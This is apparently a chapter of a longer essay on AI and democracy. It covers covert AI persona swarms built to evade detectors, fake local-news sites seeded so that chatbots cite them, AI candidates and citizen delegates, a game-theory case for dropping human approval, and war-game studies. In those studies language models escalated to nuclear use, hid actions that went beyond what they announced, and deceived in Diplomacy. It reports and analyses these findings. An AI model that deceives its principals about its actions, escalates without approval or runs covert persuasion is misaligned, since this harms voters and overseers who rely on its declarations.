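A texting agent speaks for a known candidate, but a covert operator could run many AI personas that seem to be unconnected citizens. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how this would work. Each persona would write in its own style and post at its own times, so that detectors looking for identical behaviour would miss it. The personas would join online communities, learn what people there believe, and test different messages. When one message got a better response, the other personas would adopt it, and they could keep doing this for months.

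Such a swarm could change people's minds without winning any arguments, because people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. Suppose 200 residents discuss a new bypass on a local forum, with 80 in favour and 120 against. If an operator adds 100 personas who support it, 180 of the 300 participants are in favour, and support appears to rise from 40% to 60%. Some opponents may then change their minds, and others may stop posting. A council member who reads the forum to find out what residents want would also wrongly conclude that most of them support the bypass.

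Earlier operations of this kind achieved little. Schroeder and colleagues note that when Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI removes some of that operation's limits, such as its dependence on human labour and its blunt messages. But AI alone doesn't solve the problem of reaching people who aren't already interested.

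In 2025 Schroeder and colleagues called swarms "an imminent development", but so far there is evidence only of parts of a swarm. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public, and that AI writes a growing share of social media posts. The Hindustan Times reports that a Russian network is probably behind videos in which a supposed former student falsely accuses James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of sex crimes. None of these reports shows thousands of coordinated personas that learn from each other. The difficulty of detecting a successful swarm is a reason to look for one, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

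### What chatbots tell voters about candidates

Campaigns can also reach voters through the chatbots that voters already use. According to a survey by a trade body for political consultants, cited in the Hindustan Times, at least 38% of voters had received election information from an AI search summary. A chatbot used this way is the voter's AI adviser, and whoever influences its answers gets some of the agenda control that a ranking system has over a minister.

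NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) describes an attempt to do this in the midterms. When NPR asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon presented itself as a local news outlet but had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. It belonged to a group of 37 websites, mostly promoting Democrats, that the security firm VisionHeight had identified. All but one of the sites were registered within eight minutes on 15 September.

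NPR could not find out who ran the sites. The House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement, and one of the candidates the sites promoted said she didn't know who was behind them. The operator clearly wanted chatbots to read the sites, having explicitly allowed access by the programs AI companies use to collect text and presented many articles as questions and answers, a format chatbots tend to cite.

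NPR asked 37 questions about ten congressional races, and ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its answers, often alongside ordinary sources. Seventeen of those answers cited one of the fake local news sites. Google's Gemini never cited the network, though it declined to answer seven of the questions. The exact rates are uncertain because NPR asked each question only once, and chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. The test also can't show whether McCann would have come first without the Beacon. But the difference between the two chatbots suggests that AI companies can reduce the problem.

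ChatGPT was even more likely to cite the network on questions about minor offices. When NPR asked about five Michigan city council candidates, ChatGPT cited a site from the network every time. Researchers call a subject with very few credible sources a "data void". Voters are therefore easiest to mislead in the local races where they have the fewest other ways to learn about the candidates.

The same techniques can also inform voters. Marketplace reports that chatbots had trouble with questions about the board of a Denver-area transit district, and that they often told voters that a minor office didn't exist. One of the board candidates got profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information site, so that the site would list the race. His effort, like the Beacon, was meant to change what chatbots said, but he acted openly and told voters about all the candidates.

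Chatbots also make mistakes when nobody has planted false information. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, asked the main chatbots simple questions about the midterms. More than a quarter of the answers were false, out of date or incomplete, according to the Hindustan Times.

### Can AI agents swing an election?

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that people overestimate AI's influence on elections because they overestimate persuasion in general. It cites Kalla and Broockman's review of 40 field experiments on American general elections, which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. In another experiment, an eight-month online advertising campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters had only small effects on turnout. A campaign message is only one influence on voters, most of whom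 already have a party, an identity and years of experience.

Earlier alarms also proved exaggerated. Simon and Altay conclude that older influences, such as politicians' willingness to lie, mattered much more in the 2024 elections than AI, which some commentators had predicted would bring a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Campaign agents also did badly that year. DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn't* describes a Democrat in Ohio who tried an AI system that made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes, but nearly everyone hung up within seconds.

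Campaigns used more AI in 2026, but it was still a small part of their advertising. The Hindustan Times reports at least 220 ads with AI-generated content, which cost more than $137 million to air. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) puts total ad spending at more than $10 billion, so these ads made up a little over 1% of it.

Simon and Altay wrote before Nature and Science published the two large studies of AI conversations, and before Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with experts. Their doubts about AI's persuasiveness now look weaker, at least for people who agree to a conversation. Their point that voters are hard to reach still holds, and Vector Political's own figures support it.

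At those rates, a campaign that texts 100,000 voters will get replies from 5,000 to 10,000 of them, and 500 to 2,000 will exchange ten or more texts. If 4% of the people in these longer conversations switched to the campaign's candidate, the campaign would gain 20 to 80 votes. The 4% assumption is generous, because it treats a four-point shift in preference as if four people in a hundred had changed their vote. Even if the agent were just as persuasive with everyone who replied, including those who replied only to opt out, the campaign would gain 200 to 400 votes. That could decide a city council race or a very close House race, but few others.

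The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A conversation in January would therefore do much less for a candidate in November than one in the last week of the campaign.

Sceptics also point out that opponents can use the same tools. If both candidates run equally good agents, their efforts may largely cancel out, as rival advertising often does. But that only happens if the same voters talk to both agents, and a voter who enjoys a long chat with one candidate's agent may ignore the other's. KERA News also reports that Republicans have adopted AI faster than Democrats, and the Hindustan Times attributes 88% of the spending on AI ads to Republican campaigns and allied groups. If rivals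 feel they have to keep up with each other, this creates further problems even when neither gains votes.

NPR, CBS News and the Hindustan Times published their reports before the US midterms on 3 November 2026, so they show what campaigns did but not whether it changed any votes. The results alone can't show this either. A candidate who used a texting agent may have won because of the economy, or may have lost by less than they would have without the agent.

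A campaign could measure its agent's effect by choosing at random which voters the agent contacts. It could then compare turnout in the two groups using public voting records, and survey people about whom they voted for. But even a good experiment might miss the effect. With 50,000 voters in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of several tenths of a percentage point, while an effect of 20 to 80 votes per 100,000 is less than a tenth of a point. A study that found no effect would rule out a large one, but not a small one that could still decide a close race.

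### When persuasion takes away a voter's choice

People often change their minds for good reasons, so a voter persuaded by an AI agent may still have chosen freely. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle describes an ideal in which people weigh the evidence for different views and follow the "unforced force of the better argument". She adds that this works only if they have reliable information about many positions. One way to apply this standard is to ask whether the voter would still accept her reasons if she learned who supplied them, whether they were true and what they left out.

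Deception fails this test. Suppose an agent persuades a voter to oppose a candidate by telling her that he voted to close the local hospital, when he voted to keep it open. She has made a choice, but she wouldn't have made it if she had known the truth. Human politicians lie too, often on purpose, but an AI agent can mislead voters without anyone intending it, if the candidate approved accurate material and the model added a false claim. If voters can't detect such claims, as the experiments suggest, the people who build and deploy the agents have to prevent them. A campaign has little incentive to do so when false claims persuade as well as true ones.

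An agent can conceal that it is a machine, or whom it works for. Concealing that it is a machine may affect persuasion less than one would expect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive, and participants in the Nature study knew they were talking to AI. But a label lets people decide whether to have the conversation at all, as voters in Ohio did when they hung up on the AI caller.

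Campaigns therefore have a reason to conceal their use of AI. Three companies said in 2024 that campaigns would buy their technology only if the public never found out. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and the UK to imagine that a campaigner or an AI chatbot was trying to change their opinion, and reports that they reacted negatively both to the attempt to persuade them and to the use of AI. Convos encourages campaigns to disclose the agent, and a few states have begun to require disclosure.

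Hiding who an agent works for seems worse to me. A voter who gets a text from McCann's campaign knows that it wants her vote, and can treat its claims with suspicion. If she instead reads in the Kalamazoo Beacon that McCann has the most detailed plan, she thinks a journalist has compared the candidates. Every fact in the article may be true, and many of the network's claims did link to real sources such as voting records. But without knowing who is behind the article, she can't judge whether somebody chose those facts to favour McCann. A swarm also hides how few people hold the view.

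Unequal reach can reduce the electorate's agency even when campaigns treat every voter honestly. If one candidate's agent talks to 50,000 people and the other candidate can't afford one, each voter may hear true and relevant reasons, but most hear only one side. Money already has this effect in politics, and AI could reduce it, because renting an agent costs a small campaign much less than hiring canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues think AI could help grassroots groups compete or strengthen whoever can afford the best systems.

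They also raise a possible problem that equal access wouldn't solve. If all campaigns depend on models from a few companies, those companies can influence elections by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A company might make its model refuse to defend a certain tax policy, or defend it slightly less well. Supporters of that policy would then be at a disadvantage even if every candidate had an agent and every voter heard from all of them. Voters couldn't vote out the people who run the company, as they could a politician who did this.

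## Can an AI system stand for office or speak for citizens?

The texting agents of 2026 worked for human candidates, but a few people have asked voters to put an AI system itself in office. Some researchers want to give every citizen an AI agent that speaks or votes on her behalf. An AI system in office would have a mandate to decide for voters, while a citizen's agent would have none, because she would keep her vote and could instruct or dismiss the agent. The AI candidates of 2024 and 2026 all lost badly, and in each race the legal candidate was a human. Citizens' agents have done better, but only in experiments, where most people still preferred to speak for themselves.

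### AI candidates and the humans on the ballot

In 2024 Victor Miller, a library worker in Cheyenne, Wyoming, ran for mayor with VIC, a chatbot he had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. According to Cowboy State Daily's *Meet VIC, Wyoming's First AI Candidate Running For Cheyenne Mayor* (2024), VIC would make all the mayor's decisions and Miller would carry them out as its "meat avatar". The county refused to print VIC's name on the ballot because only a registered voter can run for office. Thier (2024) writes in *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate* that VIC's name was on the ballot at first, but Laramie County contradicts this in *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller*, explaining that Miller's application listed Miller himself. Miller won 327 of 11,036 votes, about 3%, and came fourth.

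If Miller had won and kept his promise, he would have had formal authority and VIC would have had real authority. OpenAI could then have removed the city's real decision-maker by closing an account, while voters would have had to wait for the next election. OpenAI did cut off VIC's access in June 2024 because its terms didn't allow political campaigning, although Miller soon rebuilt VIC on the same service.

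Miller tried to run again in 2026, for the US Senate. Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, rejected the application and said Miller had refused to confirm that he was human. Wyoming Public Media's *Judge denies Wyoming AI candidate* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed Miller's lawsuit in September without prejudice, so he can sue again. Miller's 19-year-old nephew Landon, who according to a news release "doesn't care about politics", filed for a seat on Cheyenne's city council and planned to hand it to VIC. The local station KGAB thought this legally dubious. But a rule that candidates must be human can't easily stop a human council member from using a chatbot to decide his votes.

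Britain let the businessman Steve Endacott appear on the ballot as "AI Steve" in Brighton Pavilion in the 2024 general election. Rappler's *No hallucination* (2024) reports that the Electoral Commission said Endacott, not any AI version of him, would be the member of parliament if elected. AI Steve would talk to constituents around the clock and turn their ideas into policies, which volunteers called "validators" would score from one to ten. Only policies with more than 50% support would enter the platform, according to Desmarais's *Steve for PM?* (2024), and Endacott would vote accordingly. He got 179 votes, or 0.3%, and came last of eight candidates.

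Fox News' *UK parliamentary candidate runs as 'first AI lawmaker' with interactive AI avatar* reports that 500 validators were planned. If a simple majority was enough, 251 people could have decided how the MP for 74,786 electors voted. The AI system, run by a company that Endacott also chaired, would have set their agenda by writing the policies they scored.

Colombia's Gaitana IA ran in March 2026 for seats reserved for Indigenous communities. Voters could choose "IA", the Spanish abbreviation for AI, but the legal candidates were Carlos Redondo Rincón, an engineer, and Luz Rincón, a sociologist. They won fewer than 3,000 votes, under 2% of the vote for the Indigenous seat (Acosta, 2026, *'Gaitana IA'*). The project's co-founder, Natalia Aase, said that Gaitana organises what its users contribute rather than generating answers like ChatGPT. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Gaitana,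 a Blue AI Bot, Enters Colombia's Parliamentary Race* reports that a majority of members would determine each vote in parliament. Aase described a larger role for the two candidates, who would "decide the direction of the proposed laws" once members had reached a consensus.

Aase also said that at least 100 people had to approve a decision, and that nobody can manipulate 100 people without knowing who they are. Anonymity might protect members from bribes and threats, but somebody who controlled 100 convincing AI personas wouldn't need to manipulate any real members.

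### Two Japanese parties

The Japanese party Path to Rebirth announced in 2025 that an AI system would become its leader. The party had already lost every race it entered that summer, with 42 candidates for the Tokyo assembly and ten for the upper house, according to Jamaica Observer (2025). Koki Okumura, a 25-year-old student, became the nominal leader. Ukrainian News' *Japanese party plans to appoint AI in form of penguin* cites CNN's report that the AI system would make all key decisions, with Okumura as its assistant because the law requires a human representative. Okumura described a smaller role elsewhere, saying the AI system would decide matters such as how to share out the party's resources but would not direct members' political activities. TRT World reports that the party had no policy platform and let members set their own agendas, so the AI system had little else to lead.

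Team Mirai, founded by the AI engineer Takahiro Anno, ran human candidates who used AI to listen to voters. In February 2026 it won 3.97 million votes, or 6.9%, and 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house, according to Asia Times (2026). Its AI interviewer explains a subject to voters, asks about their experience and sometimes challenges their views. Schneier on Security's *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (2026), a sympathetic account, reports that the party collected more than 6,000 policy suggestions through another AI tool. The party's leaders still decided against cutting the sales tax, which the major parties had promised to do, and offered families a tax credit instead. Voters could punish the leaders for that choice.

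The result doesn't prove that using AI to listen to voters wins elections. Voters had spent about 8,000 hours with the interviewer since 2025, or seven seconds per vote the party received. Most of its supporters must have chosen it for other reasons, perhaps including the idea of such a party.

| Case | Who was legally on the ballot | What the AI system was to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIC, Cheyenne, 2024 | Victor Miller | Everything a mayor decides | 327 votes, about 3% |
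| VIC, US Senate, 2026 | Nobody; the state rejected the application | The senator's decisions | Lawsuit dismissed |
| AI Steve, Britain, 2024 | Steve Endacott, under the name "AI Steve" | Which policies to put to validators | 179 votes, 0.3% |
| Gaitana IA, Colombia, 2026 | Carlos Redondo Rincón and Luz Rincón | Little itself; it was to organise members' proposals and votes | Under 3,000 votes, no seat |
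| Path to Rebirth, Japan, 2025 | Human candidates, before the AI plan | The party's resources, or all key decisions | No seats |
| Team Mirai, Japan, 2026 | Human candidates | Nothing; it gathered and answered voters' input | 11 seats |

### Could voters knowingly choose an AI system?

Miller's case for VIC is that human politicians are biased and self-interested. His candidacy was unusually open. The 327 people who voted for him could easily have learned that a chatbot would make the decisions. By contrast, nobody in Germany voted for any ideas Claude may have added to the digital minister's plans. If most people in Cheyenne had wanted VIC, it would be hard to argue that anyone had tricked them into giving up their agency.

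But they would have had trouble exercising it afterwards. Miller could have answered every complaint by saying that VIC had decided, and VIC, like Albania's Diella, has no career or reputation to lose. Voters also couldn't have known what they were choosing, because the company behind the model could change it during the mayor's term. Miller's description of VIC's politics would not have helped them much either. When Thier asked, he said they were "kind of what you'd expect" from a mainstream OpenAI model.

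Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, prefer a legislator who uses AI that only she controls to turn her principles into law. She would need lobbyists less to write her bills, and voters would still know whom to blame. I think this is a better use of AI than a meat avatar, though she could also gradually come to accept whatever the AI drafts.

### A delegate for every citizen

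In 2019 the researcher César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy", in which each citizen would have a digital "twin", much like the personal AI proxy described earlier. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) trace similar ideas to at least 2005, long before software could make them work.

Suppose a nurse has a digital twin that predicts her vote on a new bill from her opinions on past ones, then casts that vote for her. The twin represents only her, while her member of parliament casts one vote on behalf of tens of thousands of people. A country with millions of these twins could put every bill to the whole electorate without requiring voters to read it.

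Anthis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo in which language models predicted people's policy choices more accurately than their political orientation did. The result is encouraging for the proposal, but political orientation is a modest standard to beat because many people disagree with their own side about something.

The agents that Anthis and colleagues tested don't rely only on a citizen's past. They interview her about the subject at hand, then argue for her in a discussion with other agents. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 746 Americans to reflect the US population in age, gender, race and political affiliation. Participants divided a budget among four priorities on subjects such as AI and privacy. Each participant tried three processes in random order, with a randomly chosen subject each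 time:

- **Direct discussion:** The participant debated with four AI agents that played other citizens.
- **AI representative:** An agent asked her three questions, then took her place in the discussion.
- **Single AI:** One model interviewed her and wrote the budget alone, using her answers and four simulated interviews.

In both kinds of discussion, a separate AI system drafted the budget and revised it after each contribution. Participants rated their satisfaction during and after each process and judged how fair it was. At the end, they compared all three processes on a scale from 1 to 10. Direct discussion averaged 7.6, the AI representative 6.9 and the single AI 6.1.

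Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure matches the results of the questionnaire given after each process, but the other satisfaction measures are less favorable to the representatives. The table gives the advantage over the single AI in standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings vary. I calculated the first and third percentages from the study's rounded results.

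| Measure | Direct discussion's advantage | AI representative's advantage | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final comparison | 0.57 | 0.33 | About 58% |
| Satisfaction after the process | 0.38 | 0.26 | 68% |
| Satisfaction during the process | 0.20 | 0.08 | About 40% |
| Fairness | 0.30 | 0.25 | 82% |

On fairness, the difference between direct discussion and the representative was too small to distinguish from chance.

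Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said. But differences in these judgments explained almost none of their preference for direct discussion. People therefore seem to value taking part for reasons other than having their opinions conveyed accurately. One participant wrote that "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". Another thought the agent "was steamrolled".

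Other participants found it hard to keep up with the bots when speaking for themselves. The "direct" discussion also included no other humans. Participants split evenly when the researchers asked them to compare an AI representative with a discussion among humans, which the study didn't let them try. Town meetings can be long and unpleasant, so some people would probably be glad to send an agent.

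### Some agents get more influence than others

Giving each person one agent doesn't guarantee equal influence. Anthis and colleagues also ran 6,000 discussions in which agents based on Google's Gemini models represented simulated citizens. On a 100-point scale, the final budget matched a citizen's preferences 6.2 points better in groups where an agent represented her than in groups where she had no agent.

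An agent's manner made a surprisingly large difference. By the study's estimates, telling an agent to write about 100 words per message instead of five improved the match by about 3.4 points, and telling it to be as uncooperative as possible instead of as cooperative as possible improved it by about 3 points. In a similar experiment with models from several companies, agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least.

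Simulated citizens may not react like real ones, and results from a small budget exercise may not apply to a parliament. Still, if citizens could choose their own models and instructions, those who knew these tricks would gain influence over those who didn't. Everyone might then tell their agents to be long-winded and stubborn, and nobody would be better represented. About 80% of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried that the system could be manipulated.

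Agents can also be too agreeable. When Anthis and colleagues had them write rules in ordinary language instead of dividing a budget, every discussion ended in agreement at the earliest possible round. The paper cites research by Taubenfeld and colleagues (2024) in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's own leanings during a debate. If a citizen's agent does this, it gives up her position before anyone has answered her objections.

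### An AI mediator

An AI mediator helps people agree without speaking for any of them. In 2024 Tessler and colleagues tested one called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a group write their opinions, and the model drafts statements that the whole group might accept. The members rate and criticise the drafts, and the model revises them. Anthis and colleagues report that participants often preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

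Suppose residents disagree about a bypass. An AI mediator might draft a proposal that the council build it only if lorries have to use it and the old road gets a cycle lane. A resident who cares mainly about the woodland on the route can object that the draft doesn't mention the woodland. The mediator has some agenda control, since it chooses the wording and could leave her objection out again. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues warn in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* that a model's summaries may omit essential details or distort what people meant. But the resident can read the new draft and reject it.

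Fish and colleagues (2024) developed a method that produces several statements, chosen to represent the group's opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. The residents who oppose any bypass could then have their own statement instead of being left out of a compromise. AI mediators can also suggest politer wording. In a study described by Summerfield and colleagues, Americans arguing about gun control accepted about two thirds of a model's suggestions, and doing so improved their conversations. Anthis and colleagues note that such interventions didn't change people's views on policy.

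Public bodies have begun to use such tools. In 2025, Washington, D.C.'s technology office deployed a platform called Deliberation.io to support public discussion. Anthis and colleagues went further and used the system that drafted the budgets to mediate between AI agents rather than people. They see earlier mediators as limited because a human has to make every contribution at the moment it is needed. This requirement makes those mediators slower and harder to scale than delegates, but it also means that people have to be there and can change their minds when they hear something new.

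### Why an accurate prediction is not consent

A delegate that predicts 90% of the nurse's votes correctly gets ten out of every hundred wrong. Suppose she cares deeply about ten of the hundred. If the mistakes fall at random, the delegate has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one of those ten wrong. At worst, a delegate with the same 90% accuracy could predict all ninety routine votes correctly and miss every vote that matters to her.

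The delegate's mistakes may well cluster on subjects the citizen knows about from her own life, because it learns her usual pattern and she is most likely to depart from it on those subjects. She may normally vote for lower spending but oppose closing the hospital where she works. A delegate trained on fifty of her votes on spending and none on her hospital would probably support the closure.

Better data could fix some of this, but even a perfect prediction isn't consent. If a neighbour correctly predicts that I would lend him my car, he still shouldn't take it without asking. I might have wanted to set a condition, or to refuse this once. The nurse could consent in advance to the delegate voting for her, but that would be much weaker consent to a particular law she had never heard of.

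A delegate also gives the nurse no reason to reconsider her views. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants changed their budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points during direct discussion and 13.9 points when an agent represented them. Some of this is probably noise, because people seldom give the same percentages twice. But the agent had received their original answers, so by the end it may have been arguing for a budget that the participant no longer wanted. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge the risk that people who aren't present can't update their beliefs. If a twin voted for her every day, the nurse might not even know there was an issue to consider.

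### People who now take no part

Many citizens have no time to study a bill or attend a meeting, and an AI delegate could give their views some weight. Suppose a council consults a town's 10,000 adults about a bypass. Only 2,000 respond, and 70% of them oppose it. Of the 8,000 who don't respond, 60% support it. The council would conclude that most adults oppose the bypass, although 54% support it.

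If each silent resident had a delegate that predicted her view correctly 90% of the time, whichever side she was on, the delegates and the real responses together would put support at 52.4%. The council would get the right answer despite 800 wrong predictions, because most of the mistakes would cancel out. This is a serious argument for delegates, particularly if the residents who usually respond are older and richer than the rest. Participants in the experiment also liked the idea of contributing to more decisions than they could manage themselves. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify people's input, not to replace it.

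The argument depends on the delegates making mistakes in both directions. Suppose they predict every silent opponent correctly but mistake 10% of the silent supporters for opponents, perhaps because the model is slightly biased against road building. They now predict 94% of the silent residents correctly, more than before, but they put support at 49.2% and the bypass loses. Delegates also have the least evidence about the opinions of residents who never take part.

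The council could check for such a bias by asking a few hundred randomly chosen silent residents what they think and comparing their answers with the predictions. It could also ask whether they want a delegate at all.

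## What happens when political rivals let AI agents act for them?

An AI delegate that votes on a citizen's behalf can wait until she has read its proposal, but waiting may harm a government's position when an agent acts for it in a dispute. People need time to read, ask questions and consult one another, so a side that requires human approval moves later than one that doesn't. If moving first gives an advantage, each side has a reason to let its agents act without approval, even when both would prefer that neither did.

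This argument is sound under certain assumptions, but there is little evidence so far that it drives political decisions. Most of what researchers know about AI agents as political rivals comes from games.

### The race to drop human approval

Suppose two neighbouring countries are in a trade dispute. Each has an AI agent that watches the other's tariffs, border checks and export licences and prepares responses. A response takes a day if a minister has to approve it, but a few minutes if the agent can act alone. An agent acting alone can buy up scarce supplies before the other country's minister has been briefed.

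If both countries keep human approval, each gets 3 points. If both let their agents act without it, each gets only 2, because neither gets ahead and a misunderstanding can turn into a new tariff before anyone notices. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. In each cell, country A's points come first.

| | B keeps human approval | B lets its agent act alone |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human approval | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
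| A lets its agent act alone | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps approval, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by automating. If B automates, A gets 1 by keeping approval and 2 by automating. Whatever B does, A gains a point by automating, and the same is true of B. So both automate and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had kept approval. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither minister is reckless or likes her agent's decisions.

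A treaty could change the result. Suppose a trade body fines a country F points for acting without human approval, and catches each violation with probability p. The average fine for automating is then pF points. Depending on what the rival does, automating brings 4 − pF points where keeping approval brings 3, or 2 − pF where keeping approval brings 1. Keeping approval is better in both cases when pF exceeds 1. If inspectors catch one violation in four, the fine has to exceed 4 points, the most a country can get from the dispute. If they catch one in twenty, it has to exceed 20.

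Inspectors would probably catch very few cases where someone approved an agent's response without reading it. A log can show that somebody clicked "approve", but not whether she read anything first. A country could employ a clerk to approve every response within seconds. It would then have perfect records and keep nearly all of its agent's speed.

Governments can also punish each other without a trade body. Suppose each keeps approval until it catches the other automating, and then automates for good. A government that cheats gains a point now but, if the other finds out, loses a point in every later round. If the other always finds out, restraint is worthwhile as long as the chance of another round is at least one half. If it finds out one time in four, that chance has to be at least 80%. Neighbours who expect to deal with each other for decades might keep to restraint on these terms, but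 a government that expects to lose office next month has less to fear from a long punishment.

Leaders might automate decisions for credibility as well as speed. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because people have less control. A leader might therefore give up the power to approve retaliation so that her opponent can't hope to talk her out of it.

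### When keeping approval pays

The dilemma disappears if an agent's mistakes harm its own side more than its speed helps. Suppose country A's agent has a 10% chance in each round of making a serious mistake, such as blocking medical supplies from an ally, and that A loses 15 points when this happens. The average loss is 1.5 points per round, so A gets 2.5 points from automating alone, less than the 3 it gets when both countries keep human approval. If B's agent is equally unreliable, both countries keep human approval without a treaty.

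If developers halve the error rate, the average loss from errors falls to 0.75 points. Automating alone then brings 3.25 points, so both countries automate, and each ends up with 1.25 points, compared with 3 when the agents were less reliable. More reliable agents can therefore leave both rivals worse off, because the improvement is enough to make them automate but not enough to make up for what they lose by racing.

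Mistakes discourage automation only if the people who choose it bear the losses and know how large those losses are. A minister may care less about losses that fall on foreign traders, or that will come to light after she has left office. In a crisis unlike any before it, nobody knows an AI agent's error rate.

Speed also matters little in much of politics. A party gains nothing by answering a pension bill in two minutes if parliament votes on it in six weeks, and a fast negotiator still has to wait for the other delegation to consult its cabinet. The pressure to delegate to AI agents is more plausible in cyber defence, financial panics and military crises, where minutes can matter. But a mistake in those cases could also do great damage, so it isn't obvious whether a sensible government would delegate.

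Two rivals may both gain from automation. If neighbouring customs services let agents clear lorries, goods move faster on both sides of the border. With 3.5 in the bottom right cell instead of 2, both countries automate because that is the best result for both. Optimists expect most delegation between governments to be like this, which seems reasonable for routine cooperation but not for contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

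### How AI models play against rivals

Payne describes an earlier study of his with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents. OpenAI's models kept cooperating and did very badly against hostile opponents. Two governments that gave the same instructions to models from different suppliers might therefore get different results.

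The board game Diplomacy is a richer test because players negotiate in private, make promises they may break, and then all move at once. In 2022 researchers at Meta reported human-level play by Cicero, a system that combined a language model with strategic reasoning. Payne summarizes this work as showing both impressive negotiation and a troubling tendency to deceive. But bluffing is part of Diplomacy, so it would be unusual for a player never to mislead anyone.

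In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put AI agents in charge of eight fictional countries in a series of simulations. According to Stanford HAI, they tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Each simulation covered 14 days and began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. The agents chose from 27 actions, which ranged from negotiating to starting a war.

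All five models were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). None de-escalated over a simulation, and their escalations followed no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, which OpenAI hadn't trained to follow human preferences, gave some of the strangest reasons, once explaining a full nuclear attack with "I just want to have peace in the world." No government would deploy that version, and all five models are now very old.

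Payne tested three much more capable models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for 21 games in total. The models played two leaders with nuclear weapons in a scenario loosely based on the early Cold War. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The two models' actions took effect at the same time.

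The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The program gave each option a score of up to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions. The side with the higher score generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
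|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% of games | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14%, both times by accident |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The ladder included eight kinds of concession, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, but no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices. Threats seldom worked. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

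GPT-5.2 would worry me most as an official's adviser or agent, because its behaviour in one setting was a poor guide to its behaviour in another. In games without a deadline, its highest action typically scored 175, which means moving nuclear weapons forward without using them. In games with a deadline, its highest action typically scored 900. A ministry that had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious. Payne suspects that OpenAI's safety training produced a restraint that gives way under pressure, though he can't prove this from outside the company.

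Claude's announcements were also a poor guide to its actions. Its low-level actions matched what it had announced 84% of the time, but when it chose a mid-level action, which in this game usually meant nuclear signalling or threats, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. This pattern would hurt two governments that relied on their agents' declarations to keep a crisis under control.

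### What the war games don't tell us

People use the most quoted figure from Payne's study, 95%, to describe different things. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to threats. Payne applies it to games in which the two sides signalled nuclear readiness and also to games in which at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. Both can be true, since 20 of the 21 games is 95%. His rates for each model imply that 32 of the 42 leaders, about three quarters, used such weapons.

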